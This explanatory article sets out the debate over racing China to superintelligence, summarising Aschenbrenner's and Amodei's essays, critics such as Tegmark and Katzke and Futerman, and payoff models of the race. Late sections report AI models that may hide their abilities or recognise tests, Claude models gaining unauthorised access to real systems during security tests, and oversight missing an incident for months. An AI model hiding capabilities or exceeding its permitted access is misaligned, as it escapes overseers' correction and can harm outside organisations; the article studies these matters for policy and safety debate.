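# Safety advocates' objections to the superintelligence race in "Situational Awareness" and "Machines of Loving Grace"

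## What did the two essays argue, and who objected?

In 2024, two insiders of the American AI industry published essays urging democracies to develop superhuman AI before China does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October. Both men thought such AI could be only a few years away, and both took seriously the danger that its makers could lose control of it. Critics who shared these two beliefs answered that nobody could win a race to superhuman AI, that governments could avoid one, and that essays like these made one more likely.

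Aschenbrenner was one of the first members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than their makers. Dubach writes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner has said publicly that OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He was about 23 and had an investment firm when "Situational Awareness" came out. Amodei has a background in biology and neuroscience and runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Most of "Machines of Loving Grace" is about what AI might do for health, poverty and work, and only the fourth of its five main sections deals with war and government. His January 2026 sequel, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described when it was published, focuses on the risks.

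### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Amodei dislikes the term because he thinks it has gathered too much hype, so he writes "powerful AI" instead. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can use a computer as a remote worker would, and can carry out tasks that take days or weeks on its own. Millions of copies would run at once, at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026.

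Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest it might be as far above people as people are above frogs. Amodei's "powerful AI" falls between human ability and superintelligence.

The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short. Once AI systems do AI research, each generation could help build a better one. This might lead to very fast progress, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably already visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI companies. Axios reported in January 2026 that AI was doing 90% of the programming behind Anthropic's products, including its own AI.

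Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to have the goals its makers intend, and to keep them as it grows more capable. This is difficult partly because training rewards a system for what it does and reveals little about why it does it. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training but lead to different behaviour in use. If a system much cleverer than its overseers turned out to have unintended goals, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Safety researchers call this loss of control.

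Chip export controls are the main tool the United States has used to slow China down. Advanced AI needs very large numbers of specialised chips, American companies develop the best ones, and the US government restricts which ones China may buy. Anthropic considers the controls a great success and favours tightening them. But the policy has been inconsistent. Phenomenal World (2025) recounts how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally persuaded President Trump to drop a ban, to the dismay of security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration.

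### "The Free World Must Prevail"

Aschenbrenner made his case for racing in one chapter of "Situational Awareness." His argument is a chain of premises, most of which depend on earlier ones.

1. Superintelligence gives whoever has it a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner's illustration is the Gulf War. In 1991 a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army, then the world's fourth largest, in a ground war of 100 hours. It lost 292 dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Billions of automated scientists, he argues, could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years on superintelligence would open a gap of the same kind. He thinks the advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could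 build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. In a fast intelligence explosion, a lead of months might be enough.

2. China can compete. In mid-2024 Aschenbrenner rated Chinese models as level, at best, with the second tier of American ones, but he saw a path by which China could catch up. It could outbuild the United States, since he expected electric power to limit the largest computing clusters more than chips would, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as America has in total. Its home-made chips seemed good enough to him, at two to three times the cost for the same performance. It could also steal the algorithms, or a finished model, from American labs whose security he thought trivial to defeat. The premise rests on a condition, that the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI". He expected it to, and wanted America to plan for "a full-throated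 Chinese AGI effort".

3. A dictator with superintelligence could lock in his rule. Dictatorships of the past were never permanent, because soldiers could mutiny and crowds could rebel. A robotic army and police force, programmed to obey one man, would remove that danger to him, and mass surveillance with near-perfect lie detection would find the dissenters. Aschenbrenner adds that he does not fear this only because he prefers Western values. He says he does not know what the right values are, and wants a world that can still correct its mistakes.

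4. A safety treaty is "fanciful". Governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for ever. Each would be tempted to attempt a breakout, a secret or sudden dash to the forbidden capability, and each would suspect the other of planning one. A footnote draws the contrast with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so that cheating gained little. Disarmament to very low levels, or in the middle of rapid technical change, is unstable because a cheat can overmatch everyone else. Aschenbrenner limits the claim somewhat: he is speaking of a tight race, and of the early phase around superintelligence.

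5. Only a healthy lead leaves room for safety. Two rivals running neck and neck would hurry through the intelligence explosion, each afraid to stop. If democracies were two years ahead, they could "cash in" part of the lead. They might pause for six months in the middle of the explosion, or move a large share of their computing power from making AI more capable to aligning it. A two-month lead would give them no margin at all.

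6. The United States and its allies must therefore win, and offer a deal once their victory is clear. China and other adversaries would get a guarantee of noninterference in their affairs and a share in the peaceful benefits. In return they would accept limits on the spread of dangerous technology, and common safety norms. Aschenbrenner's precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which help with civilian nuclear power came with American military strength behind it.

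Much of the later dispute is about the order of these steps. Aschenbrenner wants an international agreement too, but he thinks it can only come after the race has been decided.

### The entente strategy

Amodei starts from a doubt. He expects AI to improve health almost by its nature, but he sees no strong reason why it should favour peace or democracy, and he notes that better propaganda and surveillance suit autocrats. His plan, which takes up only a few paragraphs, runs like this:

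1. Democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, so that they can set the terms on which it enters the world.
2. A coalition of democracies secures its supply chain and scales quickly, which in the industry means training larger models on more computing power.
3. The coalition blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and to the equipment for making them.
4. With the lead this gives, it wields a stick and a carrot. The stick is "robust military superiority". The carrot is a share in the benefits of AI for a wider and wider group of countries, provided they support the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
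5. The worst adversaries, isolated and facing a stronger opponent, eventually find it better to take the same bargain and give up competing.

At best, Amodei writes, this could lead to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union broke up that year, and Francis Fukuyama's thesis that liberal democracy had won for good seemed most plausible then. The advantage need only be temporary at first, but Amodei hopes democracies could make it last.

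He calls all this his "current guess" and says it is very difficult. In a footnote, he credits the name to a forthcoming paper from RAND, the American policy research institute, that would set out roughly the same strategy. No RAND paper with that title seems to have appeared since. RAND has published *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), but its aim is different. Frelinger and Mueller advise the United States to put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AGI takes, and they say explicitly that their proposal is not a plan for winning the race.

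### Where the essays differ

The essays differ in tone from their first lines. Aschenbrenner opens his chapter by quoting Winston Churchill on the permanence of war, declares that "the United States must win", and ends by saying there is a real chance that the last stage of the race will coincide with a world war. Amodei tries to give people something to hope for and says he is put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets.

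Although "Machines of Loving Grace" is the milder essay, its political aim is in one respect more ambitious. Aschenbrenner's deal would not interfere in how the Chinese government rules at home. Amodei's coalition would promote democracy, and he hopes that giving dissidents uncensored AI would weaken repressive governments from within. China's leaders might therefore find his offer harder to accept than Aschenbrenner's.

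Dubach notes that Aschenbrenner expects the state to absorb the leading labs into a national project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner's chapter calls for locking down the labs immediately, building the computing clusters in the United States, and having AI companies work with the military and intelligence agencies. Amodei, who runs an AI company, describes close cooperation between firms and democratic governments, with the firms remaining in private hands.

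Aschenbrenner also says much more than Amodei about losing control of AI. He gives alignment its own chapter, and one of his main reasons for wanting a lead is to have time to work on it, although, judging from history, he thinks the greatest danger is new means of mass killing. Amodei deliberately leaves out the risks because his subject is what happens if things go right. He mentions the possibility of an AI with the wrong goals only briefly, in brackets, and not at all in the paragraphs on the entente. He also expects less from the intelligence explosion. He writes in a footnote that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that the effect will be smaller than readers might imagine because factors other than intelligence will come to limit it.

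### The critics

Gideon Futerman, a researcher at Oxford, replied to Aschenbrenner within weeks in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024). That December, he and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, an AI risk research organisation, published a longer paper, *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), which treats both essays as statements of one view. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts the assumptions behind the race and argues that they are reasons not to race. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with Aschenbrenner that the labs' security was poor but disagreed with him about going faster.

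The best-known response to Amodei's essay came out the same month. In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark (2024) quoted the entente passage at length and called the plan a delusion. Tegmark is an MIT physicist who has led an AI safety research group since 2017 and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

A third group of critics disputed the claim that a race was under way. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, attacked the recommendation the same day in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist with a large following among AI researchers, wrote a long comment on Chinese strategy, which Larks (2024) shared more widely in *Gwern on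 creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, titled his chapter on the rhetoric of the race "The most dangerous fiction".

Most of these objectors are not sceptics about AI. Tegmark cites both essayists' forecasts as evidence that AGI may be close. He refers readers who doubt that machines could take over to Amodei and Aschenbrenner, writing that "they agree with me on this" and differ only in predicting that they will keep control. Mowshowitz agrees with Aschenbrenner that everyone loses if companies press ahead before alignment is solved. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. The dispute is therefore within the safety community. Tegmark has described one of that community's two camps as wanting to "race to superintelligence safely" because they think somebody will build it anyway.

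### Which premise each objection attacks

Hardly any of these critics focus on the first premise, that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. Political scientists doubt it more often. James Fearon, for example, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligent attacker, according to Rendall and colleagues. The safety advocates tend to accept the premise and ask how a frightened rival would respond.

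| Premise | Objection | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage. | A nuclear-armed rival would then have reason to attack the project before it succeeded, and a system that escaped control could defeat the state that built it. | Katzke and Futerman; the war risk also in *Against Aschenbrenner* |
| China can compete, and will. | The evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence is thin, and an American sprint could provoke one. | Lovely in Obsolete; Gwern, as reposted by Larks; Ó hÉigeartaigh; Rendall and colleagues |
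| Democracies must win to prevent a permanent dictatorship. | Whoever controlled an American superintelligence would hold unprecedented power at home as well. | Katzke and Futerman |
| No treaty could hold. | States would prefer mutual restraint if they could verify it, and Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause without arguing the point. | Katzke and Futerman on verification; *Against Aschenbrenner* on the pause |
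| A healthy lead leaves room for safety. | Alignment is too far from a solution for the plan to be safe, and a security establishment that has learned to race would not slow down when ahead. | Tegmark in *The Hopium Wars* and Mowshowitz on alignment; *Against Aschenbrenner* on slowing down |
| Democracies should scale quickly, win, and then offer terms. | Both sides lose if either one reaches uncontrolled AGI, so there is no victory from which to offer terms. | Tegmark in *The Hopium Wars* |
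| A contest between states is coming whatever anyone writes. | Calling AI a matter of national survival helps to create the contest. | *Against Aschenbrenner* |

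## Can anyone win a race to superintelligence?

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both assume that whoever builds superhuman AI first will be able to use it. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark argues that nobody will, because the winner will lose control of the machine it has built. He reasons as follows:

1. AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. Ten years earlier, Tegmark writes, most AI researchers thought a system as advanced as GPT-4 was decades away. By October 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus expected a weak form of AGI in 2027. He does not need a date, only the order of events. Engineers built flying machines before they could build mechanical birds, and he thinks it has likewise proved easier to build a thinking machine than to understand a brain.
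2. Scaling quickly makes this order of events "overwhelmingly likely". The leading companies already spend much less on control than on capability.
3. If the West pursues the entente strategy, China will almost certainly race too, and both sides will cut corners on safety.
4. The race therefore has no winner. In an arms race the winner ends up better off than the loser. In what Tegmark calls a suicide race, both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line.

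The argument depends mostly on the claim that control will come too late. Tegmark writes that researchers have tried two approaches. One is to find ways to control a system much cleverer than themselves, for instance by proving mathematically what it will and won't do. The other is to give it goals that match humanity's interests and that it will keep while it improves itself. He sees no sign that either is close to succeeding. Most of what companies call alignment is the easier task of training language models not to produce offensive or dangerous text. Tegmark compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views, which changes what he says but not what he wants. Tegmark also expects the first AGI to be a hybrid, a language model connected to a long-term memory, databases and other programs, and he thinks research on aligning such hybrids has barely begun.

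None of this proves that control will come too late. Tegmark calls a timely solution "highly unlikely" based on his knowledge of the field. A reader who thinks alignment is hard but solvable in time can accept everything else he writes and still expect someone to win the race.

### The challenge to publish a plan

Tegmark invited anyone who disagreed to cite or publish a plan for aligning or controlling a hybrid AGI. If a company claimed to be hiding such a plan from competitors, he would say it was lying, because a company that lost the race would want the winner's AGI to stay under control.

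Several readers took up the challenge in the comments. One, Noosphere89, proposed training the AI on large synthetic datasets that illustrate human values before or while it becomes very capable, instead of correcting it afterwards. Tegmark answered that the plan had no theorems, proofs or numerical bound on the risk, although regulators require such bounds for aeroplanes and nuclear reactors. Noosphere89 thought formal proof was infeasible and unnecessary, and preferred to layer several imperfect safeguards.

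Another reader had a plan for AI agents built around language models. The agent would check the likely results of any major action against its current goal and a written set of ethical rules, and the surrounding software would repeatedly insert reminders that it was a cautious assistant. He conceded that this was only the start of a safety case, the documented argument engineers make before operating something dangerous, but thought it enough to show that the race was "not clearly a suicide race". A third reader pointed to published sketches from the research community, including work on AI control, which aims to limit the harm a model could do even if its goals were bad.

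Nobody produced the numerical guarantee that Tegmark wanted. A regulator would require one before allowing AGI onto the market, but a government that fears defeat may settle for much less. One commenter pointed out that officials who believe they can study a dangerous AI safely in a sealed laboratory may race harder the more dangerous they think it is, because they will want one before their enemies have it.

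There is also a general argument that scaling helps alignment, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out fairly despite opposing racing. Findings about weak models may not carry over to strong ones, so researchers need strong ones to study, and strong models could do some of the research. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have it align its successors, but the company disbanded the team responsible, Aschenbrenner's old team, in 2024. If progress on alignment depends on progress in AI, a general slowdown would delay both, and Tegmark's gap between them would close more slowly than he hopes.

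### Why a decisive weapon is hard to control

Katzke and Futerman wanted an argument that would persuade people who don't share Tegmark's pessimism. They adopt two assumptions from the advocates of racing: that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive advantage over every other military, and that states are well-informed, rational actors that put their own survival first. They try to show that racing is a mistake even on these assumptions.

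If superintelligence can defeat the armed forces of a nuclear power, then losing control of it would threaten the state that built it as much as any enemy could. The conditions needed for such a decisive advantage also make losing control more likely. The first superintelligence would have to outclass every other advanced AI at the time, including those just behind it. That is very unlikely unless AI improves extremely fast around that point, and fast improvement leaves engineers little time to replace control methods that have stopped working. If improvement were slow, rivals would keep up or intervene, and no state would gain a decisive advantage.

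This argument is stronger against Aschenbrenner than against Amodei. Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion and bases his military case on it. Amodei expects a weaker one, and the "robust military superiority" he asks for could fall well short of total dominance. A reader who shares Amodei's expectations could reasonably answer that his version of the race is less decisive and easier to control.

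Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that aligning each AI system would not be enough. They list five routes to a catastrophe, which they define as the death of at least 100 million people or something comparably bad. In one of these, competing firms and governments gradually hand over decisions to AI systems that each do as their owners wish, until people no longer have any real say in how society runs.

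### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who regard the race as tragic but unavoidable usually see it as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct this view with simple payoffs. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is therefore better whatever the other side does, because it yields 4 instead of 3 if the other side holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the other side races. So both sides race and get 2, when they could each have had 3.

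Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma instead. They argue that, given the dangers of war, loss of control and concentrated power at home, a state would race only if it expected its rival to race. If it were sure the rival would hold back, it would hold back too. The race therefore has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both sides prefer restraint.

Their printed table contains a slip. Read in the usual way, with the row player's payoff first, it gives 2 to a side that holds back alone and 0 to a side that races alone. Holding back would then be better in every case and no trust would be needed, which contradicts their own text. Swapping those two payoffs gives the game they describe:

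| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when 10*p* > 1 + *p*, which means *p* > 1/9. On these numbers, an American president who thought there was only a one in eight chance that China would hold back should still hold back.

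The result depends heavily on the lone winner's payoff of 2. If that payoff is *w* instead and everything else stays the same, holding back is the better choice when *p* is above 1/(11 − *w*).

| Value of winning alone (*w*) | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 | 100% |

At *w* = 10, a state would need complete certainty just to be indifferent about racing. Above 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and racing is always the better choice.

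Katzke and Futerman write that the confidence a state needs falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, and conclude that even imperfect checks on a rival could support an agreement. But that gap is 9 in every row of this table, and the confidence needed still ranges from 11% to 100%. How much better restraint is than a lone victory matters at least as much. The critics think a lone victory is worth little, because the victor would probably lose control of its AI or become a despotism. Aschenbrenner thinks it is worth more than a shared pause. The two sides therefore disagree about *w*, and this calculation cannot determine which side is right.

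### How likely must disaster be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by someone who teaches philosophy, replaces the invented payoffs with a probability. It responds to Hunter Ash, a writer who describes himself as about as far from the safety movement as anyone can be. Ash had argued that building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that held back could never retaliate. He concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

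In the philosopher's model, a mutual pause changes nothing, so its value is zero. If one side builds, it loses control with probability *q*, and everyone loses *D*. Otherwise it keeps control and gains *W*. Building alone is therefore worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is worse than a mutual pause once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If doom is as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 50%, roughly where Ash put it. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, 1%. According to the post, Amodei has put the danger at 10% or more, so on fairly ordinary values he should see a trust dilemma.

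A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputed those values, arguing that the gain from winning might be larger than the loss from doom, for instance for an ageing leader who hoped superintelligence would keep him alive. If the gain were three times the loss, the crossover would rise to 75%. The author replied that government decision-makers do not take life extension into account, though the heads of AI companies might.

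The formula does not include the damage done by losing the race. However terrible a Chinese victory would be, it cannot make this game a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody wins or loses under a mutual pause. A RAND model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a different result. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that skimps on safety, and somebody builds AGI in either case. The first country to build it receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates still has some chance, *x*, of coming first, but it is less than one half.

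If only one country accelerates, its expected payoff therefore rises by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), minus *c*, the loss the danger causes each country. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25, the gain before subtracting *c* is 0.25 × 80, or 20. If *c* is less than 20, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more, they are in a coordination game, RAND's term for the trust dilemma. The report's title suggests a firmer conclusion than this.

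Here the fear of losing does push countries towards racing, since a worse second place widens the gap between *A* and *B*. But anyone who fears losing has more reason to want an agreement not to build than an agreement to go slowly, provided the halt holds, because they could still lose a slower race.

Abraham and colleagues also extend the game over many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives. When the prize exceeds the danger and a slower pace brings higher returns in the meantime, they find cooperation easier to sustain if AGI is further off, because the steady returns from ordinary AI then count for more. When the danger exceeds the prize, a nearer AGI strengthens the case for restraint. A later RAND study by Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds existential risks that build up over time and finds that these could create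 conditions for cooperation.

### What hostility does to safety

The level of danger is a given in all these models. The earlier *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a theoretical model, not based on data, of how much danger the racers would choose to run. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster.

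The teams also feel some enmity toward each other, *e*, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When nobody knows how capable anyone is, *n* teams settle on a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or on full safety if that exceeds 1. Two teams with *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If their enmity is halved, they take every precaution and the chance falls to zero. With five teams at maximum enmity and the same *μ*, the chance of disaster is 80%.

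Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the risk of disaster. If the two hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead.

The teams in the model cannot choose to stop, so it cannot show whether a pause is better than a race. It suggests that *q*, the chance of losing control, depends partly on how much the racers fear one another. Essays that describe the other side's victory as the end of freedom raise enmity, *e*. The paper leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would rather see an AI disaster than its rival's triumph. Some people hold a version of this view, preferring disaster to permanent dictatorship.

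### Dictatorship or loss of control

Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a situation in which a rational state would race. In their scenario, the United States is on the verge of superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance that building it would end in loss of control and threaten human survival. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it and either lose control or gain a decisive advantage. The United States regards these two outcomes as equally bad. A state that cares only about its own survival will take the 10% risk over the 20% one, even though it is also risking everyone else's lives.

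Katzke and Futerman contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere and end humanity. They do not ask governments to be so selfless. In their example, holding back becomes the safer choice for America too once the chance of a Chinese project falls below 10%.

The example also depends on treating subjection as no better than extinction. If the United States thought subjection half as bad, and expected China to keep control of its AI, the two risks would be equally bad. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* thought the camps mainly disagreed about this comparison. He put Amodei's estimate of doom at 5% to 25%, and guessed that Amodei saw a 50% to 75% chance of lasting authoritarianism if nobody acted to prevent it. These are a stranger's guesses, but somebody could reasonably hold such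 beliefs. Even at the figures least favourable to racing, 25% and 50%, racing would be the lesser evil for someone who thought permanent dictatorship more than half as bad as extinction, if racing removed the danger of dictatorship altogether.

Racing would not remove all of the risk of dictatorship, since the democracies might lose. Another commenter pointed out that the two risks are linked. A human dictator can rule through superintelligence only if humans control it, so the chance of permanent dictatorship is the chance that humans keep control multiplied by the chance of dictatorship if they do. Suppose everyone puts the second chance at 80%. Someone who is 90% confident of control will then put the risk of dictatorship at 72%, while someone who shares Tegmark's outlook and gives control a 10% chance will put it at 8%. They may object to tyranny equally and disagree only about whether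 superintelligence can be controlled.

Fear of dictatorship also raises the level of trust an agreement needs. The philosopher's model can illustrate this, with doom nine times as bad as victory is good and a 20% chance of losing control. If defeat is as bad as victory is good, a state should hold back once it is 44% confident that its rival will. If defeat is as bad as doom, the game is still a trust dilemma, but the state needs to be 80% confident.

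One of Tegmark's readers argued that if the rival is certain to race, the United States should race too, even if an AI takeover is highly likely. This follows from the model, because the danger will exist either way, and racing affects only who wins if the AI stays under control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted in that case, but they answer that such certainty is implausible and that one side's actions influence the other's.

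Tegmark goes further. When a reader asked whether he would ever come round to the entente strategy, he replied that the United States and China would each give up uncontrollable AGI unilaterally, out of self-interest, with or without an agreement. For that to be rational, holding back has to be the better choice even when the rival races, which is possible if a second racer adds enough danger. Keep the payoffs above, with defeat as bad as victory is good, and suppose that the risk of losing control is 20% if one country races and 30% if both do. A country whose rival is racing can then expect −2.6 if it holds back and −2.7 if it races too. If it considers defeat as bad as doom, however, it can expect −9 from holding back and −5.5 from racing, so racing is still the better choice.

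Someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is likely and about as bad as extinction, and who doubts that China would hold back, can favour the race without making a logical error. They could still be wrong about China, about what victory would bring, or about the chance of keeping control. There is now more evidence on that last point than either side had in 2024.

### The state of alignment in 2026

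Tegmark's premise compares two speeds, and capabilities have advanced fast. Anthropic set itself an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, examined the company's mid-July 2026 models in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

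Over roughly the same period, Anthropic became slightly less confident about alignment. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised the rating to "low", though the company thought the evidence could still support the older one. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears in all situations. It also says it could be mistaken, because the models may be better at hiding their abilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

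This argument is far more detailed than any Tegmark's readers offered him in 2024, but it concerns existing models. Anthropic also expresses its central claims in phrases like "somewhat unlikely", whereas Tegmark had asked for numbers like those regulators require for a jet engine.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Because of those instructions, the incidents provide little evidence about whether Claude would knowingly attack a real target. They are more worrying as evidence about oversight, because Anthropic didn't find one incident from January 2026 until August, after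 its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

The most direct test of Tegmark's premise comes from METR's other review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had flatly answered no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, partly because METR shares a research centre with AI company staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. If those ties bias METR, they would probably make it too kind to Anthropic, so its agreement that the risks from automated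 research were low deserves less weight than its doubt about the threshold.

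## Would a lead over China buy time for safety?

If alignment research has fallen behind AI's capabilities, as the evidence from 2026 suggests, it needs more time. Aschenbrenner's best answer to safety advocates is that a lead over China would provide it. In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei wanted a lead mainly so that democracies could set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. His January 2026 sequel, "The Adolescence of Technology", makes an argument similar to Aschenbrenner's: denying chips to autocracies also gives democracies a buffer to build powerful AI more carefully.

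In "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner accepts much of what safety advocates fear. He thinks America may have to slow down during the intelligence explosion, and that it can do so only if nobody is about to overtake it. If America led by only two months, he expects it would rush towards AI far beyond human ability, while it and China repeatedly invented weapons that upset deterrence. Even if America came out slightly ahead, he thinks the victory would probably be pyrrhic.

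With a lead of two years, America could stop for six months to work on alignment and still be a year and a half ahead. Once its victory was certain, it would offer China noninterference and shared benefits in return for safety rules. Aschenbrenner thinks China would accept because it would have no better option. He would also rather America make an offer than wait for China to attempt sabotage in desperation.

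This argument can persuade readers who are not hawkish, since a lead requires only one government to act responsibly, whereas a treaty fails if either government cheats. It also addresses part of Tegmark's objection, because a country far enough ahead can stop before it reaches his finish line.

### How a sprint changes the timetable

An American sprint does not lengthen the time before somebody builds superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that without a sprint American labs would reach the edge of superintelligence in January 2030 and Chinese labs a year later. If America insists on being first, its alignment work has to be ready by January 2031, and sprinting does not push that deadline back.

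| | American labs arrive | Chinese labs arrive | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sprint | January 2030 | January 2031 | 12 months |
| America sprints, China's pace stays the same | January 2029 | January 2031 | 24 months |
| America sprints, China speeds up | January 2029 | July 2029 | 6 months |

If China's pace stays the same, the sprint doubles the lead. America still has to finish by January 2031, so it gives up a year of work on weaker models and gains a year of work on models close to superintelligence. This helps if alignment researchers need strong models to study. But if the sprint frightens China into hurrying, or Chinese spies steal the results, the lead shrinks to six months and the deadline comes a year and a half sooner.

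Slowing China down, unlike speeding America up, moves the deadline back. Aschenbrenner's plans to tighten security at the labs and keep the export controls could both do this without requiring America to go faster. The sprint is harder to justify, because it only helps if America keeps its lead and chooses to use it for safety, and if China waits in the meantime. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China at the end of the race also depends on the lead being decisive.

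### Would superintelligence be decisive?

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show that a military advantage can be decisive without being godlike. The Iraqis had had plenty of time to dig in, and attacking a dug-in force normally takes three to five times as many troops. The coalition barely matched them in numbers, but it destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31, thanks to technology such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He also cites a more recent Iranian attack on Israel, in which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles.

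Neither example involves nuclear weapons. If Iran's missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the 1% that got through would have meant three nuclear explosions.

Better technology also achieves less when a war has limited aims. The United States had a larger technological advantage over the Taliban than over Iraq, but it left Afghanistan in 2021, partly because its leaders were unwilling to do what victory would have required, and the Taliban returned to power. Aschenbrenner is thinking of a struggle for survival, in which a country would use everything it had. Making China follow American safety rules would be a more limited aim, and an advantage that only works in total war may not help much in achieving it.

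The most detailed reply to his claims about nuclear weapons comes from the political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy centre. Fearon writes that nuclear weapons let a country threaten to destroy an enemy's people without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares conflicts between great powers before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, where size and strength matter most. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by running a greater risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

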